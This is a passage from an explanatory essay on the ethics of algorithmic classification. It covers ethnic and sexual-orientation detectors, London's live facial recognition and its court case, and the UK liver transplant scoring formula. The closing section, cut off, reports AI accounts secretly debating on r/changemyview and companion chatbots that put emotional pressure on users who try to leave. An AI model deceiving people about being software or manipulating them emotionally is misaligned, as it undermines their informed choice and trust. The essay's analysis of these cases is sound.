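The perfect classifier strengthens the objection that the software exposes people, because it finds all 70 gay men instead of 47. But it flags 70 men in total instead of 100, so the police would make fewer arrests if they arrested everyone it flagged. Anyone who argues that accuracy makes the system worse therefore needs a reason other than the number of people who suffer.

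One reason is that the police are more likely to use a system that works. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera in a city where one person in 1,000 is Uyghur, and the software is right about 90% of people in each group. It flags 90 of the 100 Uyghurs and 9,990 other people. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, and the police would probably turn it off after a few days of stopping mostly people who aren't Uyghur. If engineers raise the accuracy to 99.9%, the software flags about 100 Uyghurs and about 100 other people. Half the alarms are then correct, so officers have a reason to respond to each one, and the technical improvement leaves every Uyghur in the city worse off.

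Inaccuracy does little to protect people, however, so deliberately making the software worse would be a poor safeguard. The police may trust a bad system, and Leuner points out that people in a targeted group may live in fear merely because they believe the government can identify them.

The Chinese foreign ministry defended the cameras as a way to prevent crime, and said that China goes no further than countries in Europe and America. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, but police who match faces against a list of wanted people are looking for particular individuals, whereas a Uyghur alarm flags everyone in an ethnic group. If the real aim is to control Uyghurs, the purpose is objectionable. If it is to prevent crime, the means are still objectionable, because the system singles people out for their ethnicity and not for anything they have done. Both objections would apply even if the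 cameras never made a mistake.

Software that guesses sexual orientation is harder to fix through law. A law could require consent, but people willing to reveal their orientation can say so themselves, so the software mainly adds information about people who have chosen not to tell. By banning some systems that infer sexual orientation or race from biometric data, the European Union has conceded the critics' point for the uses the ban covers.

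### Whether a classifier has a purpose

Companies often reply that software has no purpose of its own. On this view, a classifier turns a picture into a number, and any wrong lies in how someone uses the number. Huawei said it supplied only general-purpose products and had no part in the applications that determine their use.

There is some truth in this, since the same program can be part of a wrong or help to expose it. VGG-Face recognised celebrities before Wang and Kosinski used it to predict sexual orientation. Dawei Wang used an ethnicity detector to restrict his sample to white people, as the original study had done, and no one came to harm. A human rights group could even run a Uyghur detector on leaked police photographs to estimate how many Uyghurs were in detention.

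The reply works best for components with many uses. The system that Huawei and Megvii tested ran on chips from the US company Nvidia, which anyone could buy, and IPVM didn't know whether Nvidia was aware of this use. The reply works much less well for the alarm. Somebody had to decide to make "Uyghur" a category, collect faces to train the software on, and connect the result to a warning. The customer's purpose may also be in the contract. In a recording described in Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), the leader of Hikvision's internal review says that one contract in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, identified them as a group.

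A locksmith who sells blank keys can't know which doors they will open. But if a customer brings in a photograph of his neighbour's lock and asks for a key that fits it, the locksmith can hardly say that keys have no purpose. He would be wrong to make the key for that customer, even though there is nothing wrong with the key itself.

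## Live facial recognition in London

Unlike the buyers of a Uyghur alarm, the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, use face recognition to look for particular people, such as a suspect who has broken bail or a missing child. Hardly anyone objects to that purpose. The software rarely makes mistakes, the police usually announce where they will use it, and in April 2026 the High Court dismissed a claim that their policy was unlawful. Civil liberties groups still want the police to stop, at least until Parliament passes a law on it, and many critics think Londoners lose too much privacy in return for the arrests. This is a balance objection, and people can disagree about it even if they accept all the police's figures.

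### How the system works

The two judges in the case, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe the system in detail. It works as follows:

1. Officers draw up a watchlist of people they are looking for. The software turns a photograph of each person into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.
2. A camera, often on a police van, films people as they walk through a small area, and the software makes a template of each face.
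3. The software compares each new template with those on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, which has been 0.64 since July 2024, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's template. It also blurs the person's face on the officers' screens.
5. If the score is above the threshold, officers receive an alert with both images. They decide whether the match is convincing and whether to speak to the person. Under the force's policy, an alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, a search or detention.

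The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and the video within 31 days.

A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, examined 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 and found that the watchlists averaged 15,537 names. A typical deployment identified about 0.06% of the people listed, or roughly nine.

The length of the list affects accuracy, because each extra name is another person whom an innocent passer-by might happen to resemble. If *p* is the chance that the software wrongly matches a passer-by to any one person on the list, then the chance of a false alert with *N* names is approximately

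*N* × *p*,

as long as the result is small. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the police at an earlier threshold of 0.6. It found one false alert for every 60,000 faces with 1,000 names on the list, and one for every 6,000 faces with 10,000 names. Both results make *p* about one in 60 million. A higher threshold reduces *p*, but the software will then also miss more of the people the police want to find.

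### A year of scanning

From September 2024 to September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts. Ten of the alerts were false, and the police made 962 arrests.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face | 10 / 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in about 315,000 |
| False alerts per alert | 10 / 2,077 | 0.48%, or 1 in about 208 |
| Arrests per alert | 962 / 2,077 | 46% |
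| Faces scanned per arrest | 3,147,436 / 962 | about 3,270 |

The police usually quote the rate of false alerts per face scanned, which shows how unlikely a passer-by is to be wrongly flagged. The rate per alert is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, because it gives the chance that the alert is wrong. Both rates are low, and the rate per alert has fallen sharply since 2020, when 87.5% of alerts were false, according to SW Londoner. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not arrest anyone because of a false alert. Of the ten people wrongly flagged, officers left four alone and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

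Nobody knows how many wanted people the system failed to recognise, or how many of the 962 the police would have caught without it. The police also can't say how many different people they scanned, because the system deletes the templates of passers-by and can't tell if it scans the same person again on another day.

If each arrest followed from one alert, about 1,100 alerts were correct but led to no arrest. Some of these alerts were for people who were on the list because a court had imposed conditions on them, and officers stopped them to check that they were complying. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. A correct alert can therefore still lead the police to stop someone in public who is obeying the law.

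Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were Black. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the police say this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure a disparity precisely, but eight out of ten would be surprising if everyone faced the same risk. The chance of eight or more would be about 0.3% if a third of the people who passed the cameras were Black, and about 5% if half were.

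An ethnic imbalance in false matches need not come from the software. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in error rates by race or gender. The imbalance could come from the choice of neighbourhoods or the mix of faces on the watchlist, neither of which a software engineer could fix. The watchlist could have this effect because people may be more likely to resemble someone of their own ethnicity.

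### Thompson and Carlo in the High Court

On 23 February 2024, facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, whom a court wanted for breaking bail. The brother was accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A picture of his passport on his phone helped confirm his identity. The stop lasted 30 minutes, according to SW Londoner.

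Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the police to court. The police replaced their policy in September 2024 and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, so the judges had to rule only on the new policy.

The claimants relied on *Bridges*, a case that South Wales Police lost in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The force's rules let officers put anyone they wanted intelligence about on a watchlist, and set no criteria for where the cameras could go. The court held that this gave individual officers too much discretion. Thompson and Carlo argued that London's new policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras.

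This made the legal question narrow. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law", which means, among other things, that people can reasonably foresee when it may happen. A policy fails if its scope is in practice "dependent on the will of those who apply it". The test protects people against arbitrary decisions but not against extensive surveillance, because even a camera on every street, day and night, might be very easy to foresee if a clear rule put it there.

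The policy permits the cameras for three uses:

- Hotspots. The police divide London into hexagons 400 metres across. They may use the cameras in or near those where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area, and in places where they expect to find missing people.
- Security operations. These protect essential infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport, or public events where the police have intelligence of a likely threat.
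- Specific intelligence. The police must have information that someone eligible for the watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

An expert for the claimants estimated that hotspots and the approaches to them covered 85% of the police district, or 62% when he counted only roads. The police replied that the usable parts of hotspots covered 7.6% of London, once they excluded areas such as rivers and private buildings. The judges refused to admit the expert's reports. They saw no inherent link between how much of the city a policy covers and whether it is lawful, and noted that nobody had challenged the choice of the top quarter.

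The difference between 7.6% and 62% is very important to someone worried about privacy. The definition of a hotspot is also relative, so about a quarter of the hexagons in each command area will qualify on crime rate alone, however safe London becomes.

The claim failed because the judges thought the rules on why and where the police may use the cameras, and whom they may look for, together gave enough protection. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) calls these constraints "interlocking and cumulative". A senior officer must also authorise each deployment and find it proportionate. The claimants had objected that the police could choose hotspots partly by "operational experience", but the judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime in London rather than one officer's hunch.

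They were also unconcerned that some people, such as those wanted by the courts, can be put on any watchlist even if they have no connection with the area. They reasoned that if a list can be used to find somebody, adding other names does not make it more intrusive for innocent people. The extra names do not make the scanning more intrusive, but the laboratory's tests found that false alerts increase in proportion to the length of the list. At the current error rate, the extra risk to any one passer-by is tiny.

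Holgate and Farbey emphasised that they were not concerned with the "merits and demerits" of the technology. The claimants had accepted that the police could lawfully use it in principle and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. When Carlo raised the possibility that the police would upgrade ordinary security cameras to recognise faces, the judges said they would not speculate about the future. They found only that the policy was lawful, but Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that the judgment confirms "that the Met is right - and acting lawfully".

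### What people stand to lose and gain

Strangers in the street can see a person's face but usually don't know whose it is. This gives people some privacy even in public, because they can visit a clinic, a mosque or a lover without the state having a record of it. Face recognition could end that privacy, since a computer can record such visits, a task that would once have taken a team of officers.

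London's system only checks whether each passer-by resembles one of about 15,500 people, without identifying everyone who passes. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal placed this kind of scanning between storing photographs and keeping fingerprints or DNA. The London policy requires officers to treat places such as clinics, schools and places of worship as sensitive.

Big Brother Watch (2025) warns that the cameras could make London "feel like an open prison", and the group's legal officer says they treat millions of innocent people like suspects. The judges thought it relevant that the police have no interest in these people's faces and do not direct the scanning at them. A ticket inspector also checks everyone in a carriage without accusing anybody, but passengers know they need a ticket to travel, whereas nobody needs permission to walk down a street.

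Deleting the data doesn't fully answer this complaint either. If officers on Oxford Street took everyone's fingerprints and instantly destroyed those that matched nobody on a list, they would keep no more data than they do now, but many people who accept the cameras would probably object. Unlike fingerprinting, the cameras don't delay or touch anyone. Many people also don't notice them, but that hardly makes their use more acceptable.

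The cameras may also discourage people from protesting. Carlo told the court that she stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation, organised by a republican group in which she was active, after the police announced that they would use the cameras there. One campaigner's decision is weak evidence about Londoners in general, but the police figures would not reveal this kind of harm even if it were common, because officers cannot count the people who stay at home. The Equality and Human Rights Commission accepts that the cameras can help to tackle crime, but thinks the police need a stronger justification to use them at protests. The policy requires officers to consider the effect on protest but does not forbid them from using the cameras at protests.

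Critics also fear that the police will later use the same equipment for other purposes, since they could search for a different kind of person by changing the watchlist. Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly who has tracked the force's use of the technology since the earliest trials, says in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that she is not opposed to technology. She objects to the police expanding its use without checks. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It describes government documents on using live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, a very different purpose from finding violent criminals.

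The best argument for the cameras is that they protect freedom as well as safety. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. At the 2025 Carnival, the cameras picked out a man wanted by the courts for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. A woman who does not know where her stalker is may avoid far more of London than someone who dislikes cameras. The policy directs officers to consider whether a deployment would reassure people that they can exercise their rights safely.

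The police also say that 85% of Londoners support them. According to the BBC, this is the share of respondents to a survey by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime who backed using the technology to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk to themselves. The survey is good evidence of support for those uses, but not for finding shoplifters or for permanent cameras. A large majority's support also can't settle whether the police are treating a minority fairly, especially if that minority has more reason to fear a stop.

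### Applying the proportionality test

The proportionality test helps show where the disagreement lies, although Thompson and Carlo did not ask the High Court to apply it. The policy requires officers to apply a version of the test before each deployment.

Finding people wanted for rape is clearly a legitimate aim, and a weightier one than finding everyone the police would like to speak to. The police can put suspects on a hotspot watchlist for theft, criminal damage and immigration offences as well as violence. Finding suspects for any of these offences is a legitimate aim, so the policy passes this step, but a critic can reasonably say that the police justify the cameras by their most serious cases and then also use them for minor ones.

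The cameras are also suitable, because they lead to arrests, though it is harder to say how much they help. The police say that many of those arrested might otherwise have remained at large, but some would surely have been found at home or caught for something else. The police also usually announce deployments in advance, so a careful fugitive can take another route. Even so, the cameras are clearly of some use, which is enough for suitability.

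Serious disagreement begins over whether live facial recognition is necessary. Officers looking for one known man could often visit his relatives or watch his flat, without scanning the faces of innocent passers-by. But if the objective is to find as many as possible of 15,500 people with a limited number of officers, there may be no less intrusive method that works as well. Necessity therefore depends on how the objective is described, and on whether a method counts as equally good if it costs much more. The force's policy tells officers not to authorise a deployment if less intrusive methods could achieve the objective, but this rule doesn't settle how much extra cost is too much. That is partly a question of how much taxpayers should pay for other people's privacy.

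The final step is to strike a fair balance. Suppose that *c* is the average cost to each person scanned, *b* is the average benefit of an arrest that would not otherwise have happened, and *f* is the share of arrests of that kind. If costs and benefits simply add up, the cameras are worth using when

*f* × *b* > 3,270 × *c*.

If the police would have made half of the arrests anyway, they scan about 6,540 faces for each additional arrest. People who agree about the number of arrests and how much good each does may still disagree about the cameras if only some of them think a scan slightly harms a passer-by. Those who think it does no harm will approve of the cameras at almost any ratio.

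The Court of Appeal rejected this kind of sum in *Bridges*. It held that the effect on someone who was neither on the watchlist nor stopped was negligible, and that it did not carry more weight because many others were in the same position. Holgate and Farbey restate the point as "a matter of judgment not multiplication". This view has some merit, since a million people who each wait a second longer at a crossing do not together suffer anything like the loss of someone who dies there. But the police force is closer to its critics than to the court on this question, because under its own policy a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

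Neither approach deals well with losses that people share. If a few hundred people decide not to march because of the cameras, each loses an afternoon's protest, but everybody else may lose a demonstration large enough to influence the government. Similarly, most shoppers will never need anonymity in public the way journalists' sources and unpopular minorities do, but its value to society depends partly on those groups having it. A judge who assesses the harm to one ordinary passer-by will miss these losses, even after multiplying that harm by three million.

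The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give to possible future abuse. A court has good reason to judge the policy as it stands, since almost any police power could be abused. But a citizen can reasonably oppose the cameras because they might be misused later, even if the police have never misused them.

Better software would not resolve these disagreements. It could prevent the remaining false alerts and find more of the people on the list, which would increase the benefits of each deployment relative to its harms. But a more reliable system is also easier to use everywhere, so people could lose more of their anonymity as the benefits grow.

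### Developments up to December 2026

An appeal could overturn the High Court's ruling on foreseeability, but it will not settle whether the cameras are proportionate unless the claimants add a new argument.

The police have expanded their use of the technology. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, they mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture and monitored them remotely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people walked past and that the police made 173 arrests. That is about 2,700 faces per arrest, somewhat better than the earlier 3,270. British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, have also run a trial.

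The force then announced similar cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports plans for permanent ones on Oxford Street in December. According to Foot's *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (2026), the central London cameras will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 200,000 a day, they would take 16 days to scan as many faces as the whole force did in the year to September 2025. For someone who works on Oxford Street, a permanent camera on the way to work is also much harder to avoid than a van that appears for an afternoon.

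In November the police began a different kind of trial. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026) reports that for six months, 100 officers can photograph suspects on a mobile phone without their consent and compare the photos with a million custody images. Big Brother Watch (2026) calls the scans intrusive. The phone scans affect far fewer people than cameras that scan a whole crowd, so the complaint about treating everyone as a suspect is weaker. But individual officers choose whose face to scan, which revives the concern about discretion that the judges thought the camera policy had resolved.

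Searching a larger database also makes a false match more likely. With the software and threshold that the National Physical Laboratory tested, a search of a million images would produce a false match for about one innocent person in 60. The police may well use better software or a stricter threshold for the phones, but they could not safely assume that the phones would be as accurate as the cameras have been.

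Other forces still have problems that engineers could fix. In March, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused their cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The regulator's audits, including one in November, can check whether a force handles people's data properly, but a force could pass one and still scan more people than it should.

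On 4 November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised legislation, new safeguards and an independent watchdog. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said that the technology conflicts "directly with fundamental human rights". He wanted to know how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable. Ministers had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament when he wrote.

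A law could meet several of the objections if it banned the cameras at protests, restricted watchlists to serious crimes, and required a new vote in Parliament before anyone used the cameras for something else. The EU similarly restricts real-time identification by police to certain purposes. Parliament may not make expansion difficult, however, since Webster also wants it to be able to add new technologies to the framework later.

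Whatever its details, an Act governing live facial recognition would change the argument for deferring to the law. Big Brother Watch points out that Parliament has never passed a law specifically to govern it, so the police can't yet say that elected legislators have weighed the loss of privacy against the arrests and accepted it. If Parliament accepts that loss after a proper debate, critics will have a harder case to make, but an office worker who passes the Oxford Street cameras twice a day will have no more privacy than before.

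## The UK score that decides who is offered a liver

The police could switch off London's cameras, but the health service has to keep choosing who gets a liver, because more people need one than there are donors. In one year 69 people died waiting, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to rank most of the adults on the waiting list. Hardly anyone objects to its purpose, but many patients and some doctors object to how it measures benefit, because it gives little weight to the decades of life that a young person could gain.

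### How the score works

Before 2018, a hospital received livers from donors in its own area and usually gave each one to the patient it thought most in need. NHS Blood and Transplant wanted a national list instead. Its web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

When a liver becomes available, a computer predicts how long each suitable patient would live with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant. The patient's score is the first number minus the second. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists six facts about the donor that the calculation uses and 16 about the patient, including age, blood tests and the size of any tumour. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the surgeon declines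 it, the liver is offered to the patient with the next highest score.

Some livers go to patients by other routes. People with sudden liver failure come before everyone on the ordinary list. A random tenth of the livers that reach that list go to patients with less common problems, such as unbearable itching, in order of waiting time. If a donor died because their heart stopped, rather than from brain death, the liver goes to a hospital, which picks the patient itself. About a quarter of transplants since 2018 have used livers from these donors.

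The score is a statistical model, not a recent machine-learning system. Its designers fitted regression formulas to past patients' records, as medical statisticians have done for decades. One reader of an essay that called the score AI replied that the label was "a kind of snake oil". But the ethical question would be the same for a neural network. Somebody chose an outcome to predict, and that prediction largely determines who gets the liver. A more accurate model of the same outcome would still rank people by the same standard.

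### Five years or twenty

The score counts only the first five years after the decision. Let *T*₁ be how long a patient would live with the transplant, *T*₀ how long without it, and *H* the horizon, the number of years that count. The predicted gain is

average of min(*T*₁, *H*) − average of min(*T*₀, *H*),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. With *H* = 5, someone who would live for forty years after the operation counts the same as someone who would live for five.

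The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on *H*.

| Expected years of life | Patient A, aged 30 | Patient B, aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Within five years, with one | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| **Gain over five years** | **1.1** | **2.7** |
| Within twenty years, without a transplant | 8 | 2 |
| Within twenty years, with one | 17 | 9 |
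| **Gain over twenty years** | **9** | **7** |

B ranks first on the five-year count and A on the twenty-year count, though the patients and the quality of the predictions are the same. Between the fifth year and the twentieth, the liver would give A another 7.9 years and B another 4.3, but the five-year score doesn't count them. On that score, A couldn't catch up with B even if the operation never failed, because A would live for 3.5 of the next five years on average without a transplant, and surgery could add only 1.5 more.

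*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the designers' explanation that they stopped at five years because five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. This is a sensible way to choose a setting in most statistical work, but here it also meant that a patient's sixth year of life counted for nothing in the ranking. Setting *H* is a moral choice, even if it looks like a technical one, because a longer horizon would not be neutral either. It would move livers from people like B to people like A.

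In 2015, a patient group warned the service that the cap underestimated what younger patients would gain, and said that these patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives".

### Younger patients

The problem became widely known in November 2023 through a Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise. The investigation followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that a score would decide her place on the list. Her liver doctors knew little about the score, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, and worked out how much her age counted against her. She also found that her doctors couldn't override the score and that she couldn't appeal.

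Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score and another 285 through other routes, which means the score accounted for fewer than a third of the transplants in this age group. These figures disprove Trivedi's claim as he put it, but judging whether young patients have a fair chance would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

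Researchers have since calculated scores for a large group of patients, using the records of 1,808 people whom Scotland's transplant unit had assessed. The median predicted gain was 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Almost all of the difference came from the prediction of what would happen without a transplant:

| Median predicted survival, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
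|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| With a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |

Five years is about 1,826 days, so the model predicts that most people in both groups will survive nearly to the cap if they get a liver. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although it was introduced to take account of benefit as well.

The score's effect on waiting times is harder to measure. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60. But agediscrimination.info notes that younger patients waited longer even before 2018, so the score can't have caused the whole gap.

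### Patients with cancer

Another fault in the score was clearly a mistake. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to The Lancet, reported that the model predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score. For roughly the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

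This probably happened because the designers fitted separate formulas to patients with and without cancer, using different records. The patients in the cancer records may have been healthier in other ways. Each formula could look reasonable on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when somebody compared the results for the same imaginary patient with and without a tumour.

There is a medical case for asking some patients with cancer to wait, since their livers may still work well and the cancer may return after an early transplant. But that is no reason to predict that a tumour will prolong someone's life. The service updated the formulas in October 2022. In April 2025, seven patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that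 doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.)

The service found other faults too. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for its liver advisory group, reports that the service's statisticians got "unexpected results" when they re-estimated the formulas. They traced these partly to the year of registration that the model used as its baseline. In September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the lists of offers, and it stayed in place for eight days. In May 2023, the service stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

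These are all reliability failures. The service can admit and fix them without anyone changing their mind about who should get a liver.

### Whether the score has saved lives

The best argument for the score is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and patients who had transplants survived as well as before. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report this in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, which compares those two years with the years before. Several of these researchers had helped to design or run the scheme, but the data come from a national registry that records every transplant.

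More recent figures are less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery in their first year on the list ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since 2018, compared with 10% or 11% before the scheme. The early improvement may not have lasted, although the pandemic closed several transplant centres for a time, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

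It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the score, because the service began to rank by benefit on the same day that it replaced regional lists with a national one. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that lives were saved because the new system identified urgent patients better, or because it sent livers to regions that had been short of them. A national list that ranked people purely by urgency might have done as well.

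Even so, defenders can point out that older patients had been more likely to die waiting, and that death rates on the list became roughly equal across age groups after the score moved livers from younger to older patients. If the service gave younger patients their former share, some older patients who would otherwise have lived would probably die.

### What a fair ranking would count

Everyone in this dispute wants to avoid wasting livers, but they disagree about what makes one patient's claim stronger than another's. Patients A and B show where the main answers differ.

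One answer is to save as many years of life as possible. This aim is consequentialist, meaning that it judges a rule by its total results, and it is close to the service's stated aim. It favours B when results are counted over five years, and A when they are counted over twenty. It is attractive because it counts every year of anyone's life equally. But this also means that a patient who will die next week without a transplant gets no priority over a healthier one who would gain slightly more years from it.

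*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that most countries, including Australia, have ranked patients by how urgently they need a liver, partly because survival after surgery is hard to predict. Under this approach, B comes first because B would die sooner without a transplant. But the sickest patients often do worse after the operation, as *Benefit in liver transplantation* points out. In an extreme case, a surgeon might give a liver to someone who will die anyway while a patient who would have recovered gets sicker.

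Need can also mean either how badly a person's liver is failing or how little time the person has left. On the standard British measure of how badly the liver is failing, the older and younger patients in the Scottish records were equally ill, with a median of 56 in both groups, but the score that decides offers predicted that the older ones would die much sooner. If that prediction is right and need means how little time is left, the older patients needed a transplant more. The prediction may be wrong, because waiting-list records don't show how long the people who got a liver would have lived without it.

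Another view, which philosophers call the priority view, is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It can be applied by weighting each patient's gain. On the five-year figures, A comes first only if a year of life for A counts about 2.5 times as much as a year for B (2.7 / 1.1). On the twenty-year figures, B needs a weight of only about 1.3 to overtake A. It is hard to decide who is worse off, because B is closer to death but A has had 35 fewer years of life.

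Other patients are miserable without being close to death. One who was 27 at the time of the transplant told PSC Support of having planned suicide after a couple of years on the list. Another could hardly sleep for itching and was afraid of being detained in a psychiatric hospital. Such suffering does not raise a patient's place in a ranking based on survival.

Narayanan and colleagues warn that quality-of-life measures can put disabled people lower on the list, but this depends on how the measures are used. If planners multiply each year of life a patient gains by its quality, a person with a disability that a transplant won't cure gets a lower score. If they only count how much the liver disease makes a person suffer while waiting, a disability need not lower that person's place.

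Younger patients can appeal to the fair-innings argument, which says that everyone should have a chance to live to a reasonable age, perhaps 70. Someone who dies at 30 misses most of that, while someone who dies at 65 has had nearly all of it. If A and B would each gain five years from the liver, a rule that maximises years would treat them as equal, but the fair-innings argument would favour A, who is younger.

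To an older patient this looks like discrimination. The usual reply is that age differs from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough is young and later old, so a rule that favours the young can still treat people equally over their whole lives. This is fairly convincing for people who live under the rule from childhood, but less so for a 65-year-old who is told about it today and never needed a liver when young.

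The argument also becomes implausible if it always takes precedence, because A would then get one extra month even if B could have had ten extra years instead. It works better as one consideration among several. Even then, someone who has been seriously ill for most of their 65 years might reasonably say they have not had a fair innings.

Trivedi reported that his patients also found the score unfair because younger people have often had liver disease since birth or childhood, while some older patients damaged their livers by drinking. Many people share the intuition that the cause of the disease matters, but a committee would have to decide how far drinking should move a patient down the list, and it would have to trust what patients told their doctors about their drinking.

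### What better predictions would settle

Suppose the service could predict exactly how long each patient would live with and without a given liver. This would correct the mistake about cancer and remove the excuse for stopping at five years. If the service kept the cap anyway, its score would be perfectly accurate but would still rank B above A.

Judged by the service's stated aims, the cap is partly a technical fault. The service promised more years of life but measured only the first five, much as the employer in the earlier example measured how long people stayed in a job and called it diligence. Longer follow-up would help to fix this. But if the service counted whole lifetimes, younger patients would move up the list and more older patients might die waiting. With accurate forecasts, the service would know how many, but it would still have to judge whether the extra years of life justified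 those deaths.

The law doesn't settle which ranking to use either. Britain's Equality Act allows a service to treat adults differently by age if this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Saving lives is a legitimate aim, so a court would have to consider whether a ranking is proportionate. Several different rankings could probably pass that test.

Narayanan and colleagues think a health service may aim to maximise years of life, but only if it adopts that goal through a democratic process and not because it is the easiest one to calculate. The British service consulted patients, but kept the cap after one group objected to it. An ethics post on a BMJ blog argues in favour of algorithms because they force people to state their values and how much each one counts. The United States is moving towards a system that gives separate weights to urgency, expected survival and other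 factors. People can argue about a published weight more easily than about a choice of follow-up period, but only if they know it exists. The British service published the list of facts used in its score, yet many patients still did not know that survival beyond five years did not count.

### The 2025 review

The service reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review's report, describes the draft's recommendations for a simpler score based on need. The score would include quality of life if researchers can find a good way to measure it. The draft also proposed letting patients appeal, providing a public calculator, and not using age as an "unadjusted variable" in the new score.

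An appeal and a calculator would have helped Sarah Meredith find out where she stood and challenge a mistake, but they would not have changed her place if the service had applied its formula correctly. The proposal to give age less weight would change the formula itself. Age helps to predict survival, so the new score may be less accurate, and the service would be accepting that loss because it thinks the result is fairer. Narayanan and colleagues would prefer to collect better data, or to limit how far the ages of liver recipients can depart from what society thinks is right.

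PSC Support welcomed most of the draft but wants hospitals to keep choosing who gets the livers that come to them directly until the new system has proved fair. Doctors have used that freedom to help some patients the score disadvantages. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

The review was complete by the end of 2025, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe was one of the doctors who exposed the mistake about cancer. Correcting that mistake required better statistics, but he and Mumford will now have to help decide how heavily to weigh a year of sleepless itching against a given risk of death.

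## Chatbots that influence people by deception or emotional pressure

Chatbots can change what people believe or how long they stay online through conversation. Teachers and friends also persuade people, so objections to persuasive chatbots are usually about their methods. In one recent experiment, researchers hid the fact that people were arguing with software. Users of companion apps know they are talking to a machine, but many of these apps put emotional pressure on them when they try to leave.

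### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich joined these debates through accounts run by AI language models. The team told nobody, although the forum bans undisclosed bots.

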